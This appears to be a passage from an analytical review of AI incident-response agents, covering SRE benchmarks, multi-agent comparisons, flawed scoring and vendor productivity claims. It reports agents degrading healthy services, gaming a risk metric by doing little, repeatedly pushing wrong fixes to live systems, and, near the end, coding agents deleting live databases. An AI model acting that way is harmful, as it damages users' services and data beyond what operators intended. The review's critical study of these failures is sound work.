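Here $n_{\text{exec}}$ is the number of actions the agent carried out, $n_{\text{out}}$ is how many of those fell outside the affected services, and $n_{\text{forb}}$ is the number of forbidden attempts. If the agent carries out ten actions, two of them outside the affected services, and makes one forbidden attempt, the risk is 3/11, or 27.3%.

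No agent attempted a forbidden operation, so the penalty never applied. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the list of forbidden operations has just three entries and leaves out many commands that could take a service down. ReAct had the highest risk, at 21.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Runbook's risk was 2.8%, and Claude Code's was zero with both models.

An agent can have a low risk figure and still do harm. The formula depends only on an action's target, so an incorrect rollback of the right service adds nothing to the risk. An agent can also keep its risk at zero by doing very little.

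Service degradation measures harm to users directly. It counts the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds:

$$D = \int \min\{1,\ e(t) + \ell(t)\}\, q(t)\, dt$$

At time $t$, $e(t)$ is the share of requests that fail, $\ell(t)$ is the share that are slow, and $q(t)$ is the number of requests per second. Tian and colleagues divide the result by the figure from a run with the same faults and no agent. If 1,000 requests go wrong without an agent and 1,200 with one, the level is 120%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

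| Method | Level with Kimi K2.5 | Level with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| OpenSRE | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| ORBIT | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |

Runbook's level was 111.0%. By this measure, Runbook and six of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users worse off than no action did.

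Some of these differences are probably noise. ORBIT did not change the system in any run, so its level should be 100%, but it was 92.8% and 98.6%. OpsMem carried out only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5, so it is hard to attribute a 24% increase in bad requests to the agent. The apparent improvements are just as doubtful, since Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna had a level of 80.7% even though it repaired nothing. Each comparison also uses a single recording of the system without an agent, and repeated recordings would show how much the figure varies by chance.

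RAG with Kimi K2.5 is the most likely case of real harm. Users had 50% more bad requests than they would have had with no agent, and 47% of RAG's 68 actions hit no active fault. Its intervention risk was only 1.5%, so a team relying on that measure would have seen no sign of trouble.

### An unusually harsh hour

Sixty faults an hour is far more than an engineer would normally face. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours to handle, including the write-up. SRE-Marathon's rate is 360 times as high. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google's limit is for one person and an agent might watch many services at once, but no team would accept anything near this rate. A well-run team would also have fewer redundant alerts; Google advises teams to aim for about one per incident.

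Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule does not reproduce the incident rate of a typical hour. They designed it to test whether an agent can keep finding, separating and resolving incidents as simultaneous faults build up. This purpose is reasonable, because a test at a realistic rate would have to run for weeks or months to produce as many overlapping faults.

The short duration of the faults is harder to defend. Only 7.9% of the incidents in the Teams study were transient, according to Satarin, whereas every fault in SRE-Marathon disappears within about twelve minutes. An engineer at Google typically has five minutes to respond to a page about a service that users depend on, and some of these faults would be over by then. The paper gives no separate reason for removing them so soon. It may be a practical choice, since the agents repair almost nothing and the sixty faults would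 otherwise pile up.

The time limit makes the repair rate partly a measure of speed. Most agents took about three minutes to detect a fault, and Keep-agent's successful rollback needed up to five more to take effect. At that pace, even the right command would come too late for a fault lasting less than eight minutes. On SREGym, STRATUS with Kimi K2.5 repaired 40% of single faults, but Clark and colleagues report that it took an average of 22 minutes, with timed-out runs counted as 30. The same system might repair almost nothing in SRE-Marathon, even if it were just as good at repairs.

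In shorter runs, the orchestrator injected five or ten faults and left each one in place until the end, which gave agents more time to repair them. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults in the five-fault runs and 18.3% in the ten-fault runs, compared with 0.6% in the main test. It correlated, located and repaired 16.7% and 6.7% respectively, compared with none in the main test. The drop from five to ten faults suggests that overlapping faults are harder to handle even when they do not disappear. But there were only six runs of each kind, and Tian and colleagues warn that the short runs also differ from the main test in their clusters, fault schedules and time between turns.

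Stronger models might also do better. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive ones because a team that handles many alerts a day must limit its costs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* compares that model roughly to the nano versions of earlier GPT-5 models, and it costs a tenth as much as GPT-5.6 Terra. Codex and Claude Code also ran without their usual command line, and Claude Code without Anthropic's models. In Incident-Arena, where agents have an hour for each incident, the best of ten configurations of agent and model passed 64.3% of attempts, including the checks for side effects. An agent that fails in SRE-Marathon could therefore still be useful for a single outage if it has more than a few minutes to work.

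No human engineers took the SRE-Marathon test, so nobody knows how many of the sixty faults a good team would repair in time. Fu and colleagues cite one benchmark with human participants, DBA-Bench, which covers faults in a running database. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

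## Experiments that compare several agents with one

Vendors usually assume that a group of agents handles an outage better than one agent. AWS describes a sample assistant for reliability engineers as a set of specialised agents that collaborate. Komodor's *Multi-Agent AI SRE Has Landed* argues that a single generalist could once look after an application on a handful of servers, but can no longer do so when hundreds of services are spread over several clouds.

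Komodor bases its argument on human engineers, few of whom know both databases and networks well. But agents that run on the same language model share its knowledge, and differ only in their instructions, their tools and permissions, and the text they have read so far. A designer can adjust most of these for a single agent too.

### Three prompts against one

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports a very large advantage for several agents over one. Drammeh ran 348 simulated trials in a test framework called MyAntFarm.ai, 116 in each of three conditions. In the first, a single agent read about an incident and recommended actions. In the second, three agents handled diagnosis, planning and risk assessment in turn. The third simulated an engineer reading dashboards by drawing a time from a distribution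 centred on 120 seconds, and it recorded no advice.

| Condition | Trials with actionable advice | Mean Decision Quality | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.7% | 0.403 | 41.6 seconds |
| Three agents | 100% | 0.692 | 40.3 seconds |

An "agent" in this experiment is one call to a language model with its own prompt. It has no tools and does not run in a loop, so neither condition contains an agent in the usual sense. Drammeh compared one long prompt with a chain of three short ones, in which the planner's prompt included the diagnosis and the risk assessor's prompt included the plan. All the calls went to TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters and was very small even for 2025.

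Every trial also used the same incident. A login service fails on 45% of requests after an upgrade to version 2.4.0, and the right response is to roll back to version 2.3.0 and check the database connection pool. Running this incident 116 times shows how consistently the software handles it, but not how it would handle a full disk or a broken network. Drammeh acknowledges this limit and planned at least five more scenarios. He also suggests that such large improvements must reflect something general about the architecture, but that doesn't follow, because the prompts may suit this particular incident.

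### What Decision Quality rewards

Drammeh devised the score himself. For each trial,

$$DQ = 0.4V + 0.3S + 0.3R$$

Validity, $V$, is the share of recommended actions that are technically feasible. Specificity, $S$, is 1 for an action that contains a version number or a command such as `kubectl`, 0.67 for one that only names a service, and 0 for vague advice such as "check logs". Correctness, $R$, depends on how many words an action shares with the nine-word reference answer "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". The software averages $S$ and $R$ over the actions in a trial, and advice counts as actionable if the total exceeds 0.5.

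Every action in both conditions was valid, so every trial started with 0.4 points. The single agent's mean score was 0.403, only 0.003 above that minimum. In a typical trial, it advised the reader to investigate recent changes and review system metrics, which is little help. The three agents averaged 0.557 for specificity and 0.417 for correctness, which gives a mean score of 0.4 + 0.167 + 0.125 = 0.692.

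The score does not measure whether the advice would end the outage. Applying the published rules to three invented recommendations shows the problem:

| Recommendation | $V$ | $S$ | $R$ | $DQ$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `check logs` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| `rollback auth-service deployment` | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| `kubectl delete deployment auth-service` | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The last command would shut down the login service. It gets the highest score because it is a well-formed kubectl command and shares two words with the reference answer. It would also score higher than the three agents' average, which includes the score for a sensible but vague step to watch the error rate after the rollback. Drammeh concedes that the score measures the form of the advice, not its meaning, and he planned to have engineers rate a sample of the trials.

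### The prompts behind the gap

The prompts also give the group an advantage. The planner is told to give specific commands, with `kubectl` and `systemctl` as examples, and version numbers, and the scoring software checks for both. The single agent's prompt mentions specific commands once, as part of a request for three different things, and contains no request for version numbers. Of the prompts printed in the paper, only the risk assessor's lists version 2.3.0 as the last stable release, so a single agent working from its printed prompt could only have guessed that number.

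A simple control would be a single call with all the same facts and the planner's more demanding instructions. Drammeh does not report such a control, so the gap may come entirely from the wording of the instructions.

All 116 three-agent trials also received exactly the same score, although the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, at which its answers would normally vary. Drammeh credits the orchestration and argues that a company could rely on it to make contractual promises about quality. But passing text from one agent to the next does not make a model's answers repeatable, and a change in the first answer would normally carry over into the next two. A fixed random seed, or stock text in the program that assembles the answers, could produce identical scores, and a replication would have to rule out both.

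The finding that both systems took similar times is easier to accept, though the means exclude one single-agent trial that hung for 67 minutes. No three-agent trial hung like this, which Drammeh takes as a sign of fault tolerance, but one hang is too few to support that conclusion. If each system had a 1-in-116 chance of hanging in any trial, 116 trials would still have about a 37% chance of including no hangs.

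Drammeh expects that a larger model might raise the single agent's score to about 0.60 and the group's to about 0.85. These figures are guesses, but 0.60 is above the threshold for actionable advice, so if he is right, a better model could remove most of the contrast between 1.7% and 100%.

### STRATUS and Claude Code on the same model

SREGym offers a more demanding comparison because the agents have to repair a running system. Clark and colleagues ran both STRATUS and Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6, with these results in the quiet cluster:

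| Measure | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 61.5% | 72.6% |
| Successful mitigation | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| Both in one run | 54.8% | 60.7% |
| Mean time to diagnosis | 114 seconds | 293 seconds |
| Mean tokens per run | 812,000 | 1.47 million |

Complete successes numbered 148 in one set of 270 runs and 164 in the other. Even if the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, so the six-point gap could easily be chance. The 11-point gap in diagnosis is harder to attribute to chance.

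STRATUS used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than Claude Code. Dividing token use by success rate gives about 1.5 million tokens per complete success for STRATUS and 2.4 million for Claude Code. A team that cares mostly about token costs might therefore prefer STRATUS despite its lower success rate.

These results don't isolate the effect of using several agents, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's lead in mitigation to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again, and its lower token use to software that filters the telemetry before the model reads it. A single agent could have both features. STRATUS also has purpose-built tools for metrics, traces and service dependencies, which account for 15–17% of its tool calls. Claude Code has to find the same data sources and write its own queries, and only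 2–3% of its calls go to those sources.

STRATUS's lead in mitigation also depends on the kind of problem. Converting the published percentages into runs gives these numbers of successful repairs:

| Problems | Runs per system | STRATUS | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 from older benchmarks | 102 | 85 | 73 |
| 43 similar ones | 129 | 104 | 102 |
| 13 new kinds of failure | 39 | 23 | 29 |

STRATUS's whole lead comes from problems that SREGym took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, the benchmarks on which Chen and colleagues first tested STRATUS. STRATUS's tools and command rules may suit those problems well. Claude Code repaired more of the problems with new kinds of failure. STRATUS uses the same agents on every set of problems, so having several agents cannot by itself explain why its lead disappears on the new ones.

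### Changing one part at a time

Removing an agent and leaving everything else unchanged is a better way to find out what it contributes. *SelfHeal* (2026) includes such a test, although its subject is repairing bugs in the code of language-model agents, not ending outages. The full system, running on Gemini 3 Pro, repaired 59.5% of the bugs. It repaired 51.4% without its critic agent, 45.9% without web search, and 40.5% without its written rules for fixing bugs.

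These rates correspond to 22, 19, 17 and 15 repairs out of 37, so the system made three fewer repairs without the critic, five fewer without web search, and seven fewer without the written rules. With so few bugs, the order could change in another test, but the extra agent seems to have helped less than better information did. The system located the faulty code equally often with and without the critic, so the critic, if it helped at all, helped the system get the fix right. Removing the critic also removes the computation it used, which may explain some of the drop in repairs.

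Access to tools can matter far more than the difference between STRATUS and Claude Code. *OperAID*, by de Castro, Vandikas and colleagues, tested agents on a live 5G core, the central software of a mobile network, running on Kubernetes. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reports that access to tools raised the agents' average repair success rate from 10.9% to 61.1% across 900 experiments. A larger model alone did not guarantee success. Balasubramanian worked from *OperAID*'s abstract and does not break the averages down by model or type of fault, so they are only a rough guide.

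The 50-point gain came from tools, not from more agents. If a well-equipped group is compared with a poorly equipped single agent, the tools could easily produce the whole difference. Martini's result has the same problem. He reports a 20.46% gain over the previous best system for diagnosis on Kubernetes while using a more compact model, but his design combines several agents and triage rules with a map of the cluster and software that condenses the telemetry. The overall gain does not show how much each of these contributed.

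### The cost of passing work on

Dividing the work also creates new ways to fail. LaunchDarkly, a software company, connected three agents so that one triages an alert and plans a change, another reviews the plan and can rewrite or reject it, and the third writes the code. The company reports that getting the agents to pass work to each other reliably was much harder than getting any one agent to do its job well. In response, it routed every handoff through Jira, a ticket-tracking program, so that each agent works from the same written record. This is one team's account and includes no comparison with a single agent, but it is consistent with the STRATUS run in which misleading notes led the next attempt back to a healthy component.

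The software that connects agents also has faults. Balasubramanian cites a study of 409 fixed bugs in five multi-agent frameworks, where only 47% of the fixes to model integration came with tests. He also describes *ResMAS*, which found that a group's ability to withstand the failure of one agent depends on its prompts and on which agents communicate with each other. A result for one group of four agents may therefore not hold for four agents with different prompts or connections.

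### Comparing at equal cost

A group of agents often makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra computation can improve results regardless of how it is organised. One study in Balasubramanian's review found that agents' accuracy rises with the computation they use, with diminishing returns. For a fair comparison, the single agent should be allowed as much computation as the group.

Suppose a single agent repairs an outage with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a group of agents costs $k$ times as much per attempt. For the same money, the single agent can make $k$ attempts. If they are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability

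$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, this gives 87.5%. A three-agent system that succeeds 70% of the time would look much better than one attempt by the single agent, but worse than three. The formula overestimates the single agent's success rate, because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistake. For example, the agents misdiagnosed SREGym's faulty disk every time, so extra attempts would probably not have helped. Retrying also requires a reliable check on whether the last repair worked and a way to undo it if it did not.

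*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) shows how to control for extra attempts in tests where an agent's tools fail. An orchestrator designed to recover from such failures completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for making a new plan each time. When all three methods had the same number of recovery attempts, the orchestrator still did best at every number tested. Its lead was largest with only one attempt, so extra attempts do not explain it. The experiment compares recovery methods rather than numbers of agents, and one attempt may use more resources than another, but the same control would work for comparing a group of agents with a single agent.

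### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test of STRATUS would compare it with a single agent that handles detection, diagnosis and mitigation. That agent would have the same model, temperature, tools, filtered telemetry, command checks and undo mechanism. Its prompts would contain the same facts and ask for the same level of detail. Both systems would have the same limits on money and time, and every handoff and review would count towards them. Running each system with and without undo would show whether undo helps a group of agents more than a single agent.

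The test also needs a baseline with no language model. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) criticises K8sGPT, HolmesGPT and Robusta, three open-source tools for Kubernetes, for publishing no such comparison. Without one, a high success rate may only mean that the incidents were easy. SRE-Marathon used Runbook, the fixed table of alerts and actions, as its baseline. The same paper that criticises the three tools also calls for researchers to set their decision rules before seeing the results and to run enough trials to account for noise in the scores.

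A test would need about 1,100 independent runs of each system, four times as many as SREGym's 270, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between STRATUS and Claude Code. Giving both systems the same incidents would reduce that number. The test has to cover many kinds of failure, including some that neither design team has seen, so repeating one incident a thousand times would not be enough.

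One of the main reasons to divide the work is to keep write access away from the agents that investigate, and success rates alone would not measure that benefit. The test should also count unnecessary changes, damage to healthy services and requests that fail during repairs. A group that repairs no more outages than a single agent could still be the better choice if it does less harm.

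## Productivity figures from operators and vendors

Companies that use agents on their own services can measure things that can't be measured on a test cluster, such as how long real outages last and how much work they cause. Several report large savings, but most of their figures cover only the time taken to find the cause. A company can cut that time sharply while its customers wait almost as long as before for service to be restored.

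### From 52 minutes to 12

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has one of the better-documented systems. *KRCA* (2026) describes agents that look for the causes of failures and report them to engineers, who make the repairs. Between 2024 and October 2025, Kuaishou's engineers took an average of about 52 minutes to locate a root cause. With KRCA in use, the average fell by 77.3% to 11.8 minutes for failures between October 2025 and March 2026.

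KRCA starts with ordinary software. An alert points to one API, a function that a service offers to other programs. The software follows the calls from that API to the services it depends on and scores how well each one explains the trouble. In the paper's example, two calls in a row score 0.9 and 0.86, so the search continues along them. Another scores 0.3, and the search drops it. When the problem is slow responses, half the weight in the score goes to this ratio:

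$$F(P,C) = \frac{\text{QPS}_C}{\text{QPS}_P} \cdot \frac{\sum_t |c_t - c_{t-1}|}{\sum_t |p_t - p_{t-1}|}$$

$P$ is the API that makes the call, $C$ is the API that receives it, and QPS is the number of requests each handles per second. The terms $p_t$ and $c_t$ are the readings for $P$ and $C$ at time $t$. Suppose $P$ handles 1,000 requests a second and $C$ handles 500. If the response time of $C$ swings by a total of 80 milliseconds and that of $P$ by 50, the ratio is 0.5 × 80/50 = 0.8, so $C$ could account for much of the trouble in $P$.

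The software keeps the three most suspicious services and arranges their abnormal metrics in a rough graph of causes and effects. The language models start only after this step. A main agent assigns the links in the graph to nine specialist agents, in subjects such as traffic and processors, which look for evidence for or against each link.

Engineers can start work before the agents finish, because KRCA shows them the suspicious services within five seconds and the abnormal metrics within ten, while the agents' report takes up to three minutes. Some of the 40 minutes saved may therefore come from the parts of KRCA that need no language model.

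Kuaishou tested the system on 300 past failures, removing or simplifying one part at a time to estimate how much each part matters. It counted how often the system's first answer was right.

| Version | Right service | Right type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88% | 79% |
| No memory of past failures | 81% | 74% |
| One agent instead of several | 75% | 67% |
| No graph of causes and effects | 72% | 61% |
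| No detailed search along API calls | 64% | 76% |

This test shows the effect of using several agents instead of one more clearly than the comparison of STRATUS with Claude Code, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The group found the right service in 39 more of the 300 failures than the single agent did, a difference too large to put down to chance. The paper doesn't report whether the single agent had as much computation as the group. The search along API calls, which is ordinary code, helped even more in finding the right service.

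### How often the diagnosis was right

In live use, KRCA named both the right service and the right type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. In the test, it got the type right in 79% of cases, so it can't have gotten both right more often than that. The small difference could be due to chance or to slightly easier live incidents. The engineers responsible for each service determined the correct answers in their postmortems, probably after reading KRCA's report, which may have influenced some of their conclusions.

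KRCA mostly failed where an important service lacked the necessary metrics, or where several services failed together and the agents could not separate the cause from the noise. The paper doesn't report how much time engineers lost to these wrong answers, but a rough calculation suggests that the average hides two very different groups. In one failure that the paper describes in detail, diagnosis took about five minutes. If every correct diagnosis took that long, the time $x$ for the others would have to satisfy

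$$0.82 \times 5 + 0.18x = 11.8$$

which gives about 43 minutes, not far below the old average of 52. This is only an illustration, because the 82% and the 11.8 minutes describe different sets of incidents. It would mean that KRCA saves a great deal of time on most failures and very little on the rest.

### Before and after

Kuaishou compared incidents from two different periods rather than similar incidents from the same period. Other changes in or after October 2025, such as better dashboards or a different mix of failures, could therefore have contributed to the improvement. In the paper, an incident also counts as a failure only if engineers don't contain it quickly. This may make KRCA look worse than it is, because fast diagnosis can keep easy incidents from becoming failures, which leaves a larger share of hard ones in the later average.

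A fall from 52 minutes to 11.8 is still too large to dismiss, but companies have reported similar improvements without teams of agents. *KPIRoot+* (2025) describes a statistical method that looks for metrics that resemble the alarming one and may have caused it. Over more than ten months in eighteen network services, the method cut the average time to locate a root cause from 30 minutes to 5, or 83%. Balasubramanian cites a financial company with about 1,000 small services that cut incidents by 84% after repairing old weaknesses in its software design.

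In the failure that took five minutes to diagnose, a storage program crashed, and the effects spread through three layers of services to a recommendation service. Similar failures typically took about 30 minutes to diagnose before KRCA. Kuaishou estimates that the outage cost $5,200 a minute in lost sales, so the 25 minutes saved would be worth $130,000.

This assumes that finding the cause 25 minutes sooner also ended the outage 25 minutes sooner, but the paper gives no recovery time for this failure. The estimate also counts the full value of missed purchases, although some customers may have bought later and Kuaishou would not have kept the whole price as profit. *KRCA* concludes that the system substantially reduces MTTR, but the 52 and 11.8 minutes measure only the time to locate the cause.

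### Smaller savings and fewer alerts

The reported time saving is much smaller for XiHe, another diagnosis system, but it comes from a larger number of incidents. According to Balasubramanian, XiHe assisted in more than 3,000 incidents over 12 months and cut the time to find the root cause by 25.8%. Its accuracy was 94.6%, and 95.1% of users were satisfied.

XiHe appears to be more accurate than KRCA, but its percentage time saving is only a third as large. These figures don't show which system is better, because a team that already finds causes quickly has less time to save, and engineers at one company may spend longer checking a correct answer than those at another. The companies may also use different rules for counting a diagnosis as correct. Minutes saved per incident would be more useful for planning, but calculating them from a percentage requires the original time.

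*Bian Que* (2026) reports that a set of agents that help run an online system cut MTTR by more than 50%. It compares the month before deployment with the six months after. A single long outage could distort a baseline of only one month.

The number of alerts also fell, by 75%, and the share that needed no action dropped from 80% to 15%. For every 1,000 alerts before the change, 200 needed action. Afterwards there were 250 alerts, and about 212 of them needed action. Engineers therefore had about as many real problems as before but far fewer unnecessary interruptions.

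Fewer alerts help whoever is on call and may explain part of the faster recovery. The paper attributes the lower MTTR to both faster diagnosis and the lighter load on engineers. Some of the reduction in alerts came from catching unstable releases earlier, which would probably have helped even without a diagnosis agent.

The figures for two more systems in Balasubramanian's review are hard to interpret without definitions. OncallX responds to engineers in 21 seconds and triages a problem in 4, but these times measure the software's speed, not how long an outage lasts. For DualLane, which handles common requests with plans its developers have checked in advance, the review gives a figure of "7.1% agent-induced errors" after more than a year of use. It does not define that figure, which could be a share of all requests or of all errors. If 100 of 1,000 requests went wrong, the agent caused 71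 of the errors under the first reading and about seven under the second. Under either reading, an error could be anything from a badly chosen chart to a harmful command.

### Reports by the companies that built the agents

Balasubramanian found 88 studies of language-model agents for cloud operations. He could tell from the abstracts how the agents were tested in 56 of them, and 22 of those (39%) used data from live systems or described agents in live use, compared with 16% across all the cloud research he reviewed. His counts are approximate because he worked alone and used a language model to apply his criteria to titles and abstracts, but the field clearly has a fair number of reports from real companies.

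In the November 2026 study, Balasubramanian cautions that every production report came from the operator that had built the agent. He found no independent replication and no common benchmark for comparing companies' results. He also thinks a bias towards positive results is likely, since a company has little reason to write a paper about an agent that saved no time.

The reported numbers may still be accurate, since an operator knows its own incidents better than an outsider would, and its engineers would have to work with a bad tool. But the builder chooses the period, the incidents and the definition of success, and outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis. Kuaishou, for example, keeps its incident data confidential, though it plans to release KRCA's code. By contrast, LatentScope, an earlier diagnosis method used at eBay, has both public code and public data.

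### Thirteen minutes on a Sunday night

Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes a single incident in more detail. He works on Kiro, an AWS coding assistant, and his team uses Kiro to investigate alarms in the service that carries Kiro's requests to language models. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because one model's responses were stalling halfway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

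A program that watches the ticket queue had started a separate agent session for the alarm. In the team's system, a strong model leads each investigation and passes smaller tasks to agents on cheaper models. For difficult judgments, it queries models from three companies in parallel and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. The lead agent has an index of 107 written playbooks and opens only the one that fits the alarm, because loading them all would leave too little room for the investigation.

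The agent concluded that the stalls came from either a bug or a problem with scaling capacity. Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every other explanation, but these two causes need different repairs, and the on-call engineer had to decide whether to escalate to another team or address the bug. Somarouthu doesn't report which cause it was or when the service recovered. The post is good evidence that an agent can narrow down a real incident in under 15 minutes, but it isn't evidence of a 13-minute recovery.

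There is also no human investigation time to compare it with. Somarouthu argues that a human investigation would not have started at that hour. That may be true of his team, but it would not be true of a team with Google's five-minute response time, so the advantage depends on a company's overnight staffing.

His other example is stronger evidence for the agent's usefulness. During an earlier incident that seemed to affect the whole model, the agent matched every failed response with the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but would have had to search dozens of accounts during the incident.

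The post also reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The share is high because most of an investigation consists of looking things up, and it is reassuring only if none of the other calls can do much damage. An investigation with 100 tool calls would still include about three of those. The agent's tools connect it to tickets, Slack, code review and release pipelines, and a release carries much more risk than a comment on a ticket.

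Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections by engineers against thousands of completed runs. Without exact numbers, the correction rate could be 2% (200 in 9,000 runs) or 45% (900 in 2,000). The count also leaves out mistakes that engineers didn't notice. The team stores each correction and gives it to every later session, so a wrong correction can spread as easily as a right one. At one point, the system that collects these corrections accepted whatever text was waiting to be processed.

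### What vendors count

AWS advertises up to 75% lower MTTR and 94% root-cause accuracy for its DevOps Agent. Middleware, which sells monitoring software, claims to resolve more than 80% of issues automatically. New Relic, another monitoring company, claims that AI reduces the time spent on incidents by 25%. These figures measure four different things, so buyers can't use them to rank the products.

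A claim of "up to 75%" describes the best result, not a typical one. If nine customers cut their MTTR by 10% and one cut it by 75%, the claim would be true, but the average reduction would be 16.5%. The customers who supply such figures are often early users who agreed to work with the vendor. They may have unusually good telemetry or more room for improvement than most, and customers who soon gave up on the product are unlikely to be included.

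The meaning of a 94% accuracy figure depends on which incidents it includes. Suppose an agent investigates 100 incidents, names a cause in 50 and is right in 47. Its accuracy is 94% across the incidents where it named a cause, but only 47% across all incidents. The figure also depends on who judges the answers, and whether they check them against the eventual repair or just find them convincing. The best diagnosis rate in the SREGym benchmark was 72.6%.

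Middleware's figure depends on what counts as an issue. Kubernetes already replaces failed pods without a language model, so a product that counted each replacement as a resolved issue could easily exceed 80%. That rate would be much harder to reach if the product counted only outages that would otherwise have woken an engineer. An issue may also close because the problem went away on its own.

New Relic's 25% figure measures work, which can fall without outages getting shorter. If four engineers join a one-hour call and an agent makes one of them unnecessary, the company saves 25% of their time, but customers still wait an hour. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent for finding root causes in large recommendation systems. Its two separate goals are to shorten the time from detection to mitigation and to reduce the effort engineers spend before mitigation. If New Relic's figure compares customers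 who use AI with those who don't, the two groups may also differ in size, skill or how well they monitor their systems.

Resolve AI, which sells agents for on-call work, reported a more specific result in November 2026. The score for its SRE-1 rose from 6.9% to 38.8% on 49 hard cases. Vendors rarely publish results in which their product fails most of the time. With so few cases, the margin of error on the higher score would be about 14 percentage points in either direction if each case counted once. The lower score isn't a whole number of cases (6.9% of 49 is 3.4), so the scores must be averages over repeated attempts or include partial credit.

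If Resolve AI had selected the hard cases because an earlier system failed on them, some of the gain would appear on any second attempt, since a system that sometimes succeeds will solve a few of its past failures by luck. A score on hard cases also can't be used as the success rate for a normal week, when most incidents are easier.

### A faster diagnosis within a long outage

Besides diagnosis, an outage includes the time before diagnosis starts and the time it takes to restore service afterwards. If an agent cuts diagnosis time by 75% and the other stages take as long as before, an 80-minute outage becomes less than 60 minutes shorter.

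| Part of the outage | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reach the right engineer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Find the cause | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Restore service | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| **Total** | **80 minutes** | **65 minutes** |

The outage is 15 minutes shorter, a cut of about 19%. In general, if diagnosis takes $D$ minutes of an outage of $T$ minutes and an agent reduces it by a fraction $r$, the outage gets shorter by the fraction

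$$r \times \frac{D}{T}$$

Cutting diagnosis time by 75% would shorten this outage by about 19% (0.75 × 20/80 = 0.19). Even an instant diagnosis would shorten it by only 25%. Faster diagnosis alone can cut an outage by 75% only if diagnosis takes up at least three quarters of it. Some outages are like that, particularly when a fault spreads through many services, but a team would have to check its own records to know how common they are.

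The saving can be larger if the agent starts when the alert fires, so that a diagnosis is ready when the engineer arrives. It can also be zero if responders restore service before they look for the cause, because a faster diagnosis then helps the team fix the bug sooner but makes no difference to customers.

Recovery time also varies widely. *Diviner* examines several thousand incidents and reports that the median time to mitigation differed by more than a factor of ten, both between causes and within them. Engineers could end some incidents by reverting a change or moving traffic. Others required them to repair data or retrain a machine-learning model and then check the result across several services, and a faster diagnosis does not shorten the retraining.

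These differences can also make an agent look effective when it does nothing. Suppose half of a team's incidents take 10 minutes to resolve and half take 120, for an average of 65. The next quarter, 80% take 10 minutes and 20% take 120. The average falls 51%, to 32 minutes, although the team resolved neither kind of incident any faster. A company could avoid this mistake by comparing incidents with similar causes, or by giving the agent only a random half of its incidents and comparing the two halves.

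### Time lost to wrong fixes

Alex Palcuie of Anthropic finds the agents very fast at reading logs but warns that they mistake correlation for cause. Anthropic sells the models, so his warning is more credible than praise alone would be. The SREGym results also support the warning, since agents there tended to blame the first suspicious thing they saw.

Outages produce many misleading correlations. During a retry storm, for example, traffic and errors rise together. An agent that reads the logs quickly may attribute the failure to too many users and recommend more servers. If the real cause is a bad setting, adding servers may waste the team's time without fixing the problem.

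*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent's work on eight incidents in ten days. Six involved the code that keeps simultaneous changes to a database from interfering with each other. The agent eventually found the right answer every time, but it often announced a cause, released a fix, and then withdrew it. Each wrong guess led to another release to the live system. The team made two to four such releases on every day with an incident and changed one file fourteen times.

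Measurements sometimes caught the agent's mistakes before it changed anything. When the system was processing work too slowly, measurements ruled out six of the agent's explanations, and the eventual fix was to raise one limit from five to eight. Counting only final answers would give the agent a perfect score across all eight incidents and leave out the withdrawn fixes.

Wrong fixes could remove much of the saving in the 80-minute example. Suppose the agent always reports a cause in five minutes but is wrong one time in five. The team then spends 15 minutes on a fix that doesn't work and 20 minutes finding the cause by hand, so the diagnosis takes 40 minutes instead of 5. On average it takes

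$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 40 = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

and the outage lasts 72 minutes, only 10% less than without the agent. If the company stopped the clock at the agent's first report, it would still measure a 75% faster diagnosis. The calculation also assumes that the wrong fix does no harm beyond the lost time.

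## Accidents in which agents changed live systems

A wrong fix that destroys data does far more harm than one that only wastes time. In 2026, several developers reported that agents had deleted their live databases. The best-documented case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. These accidents involved coding agents, which developers use to write and change software, rather than teams of agents responding to outages. Incident-response agents could still run into several of the same problems.

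### Nine seconds at PocketOS

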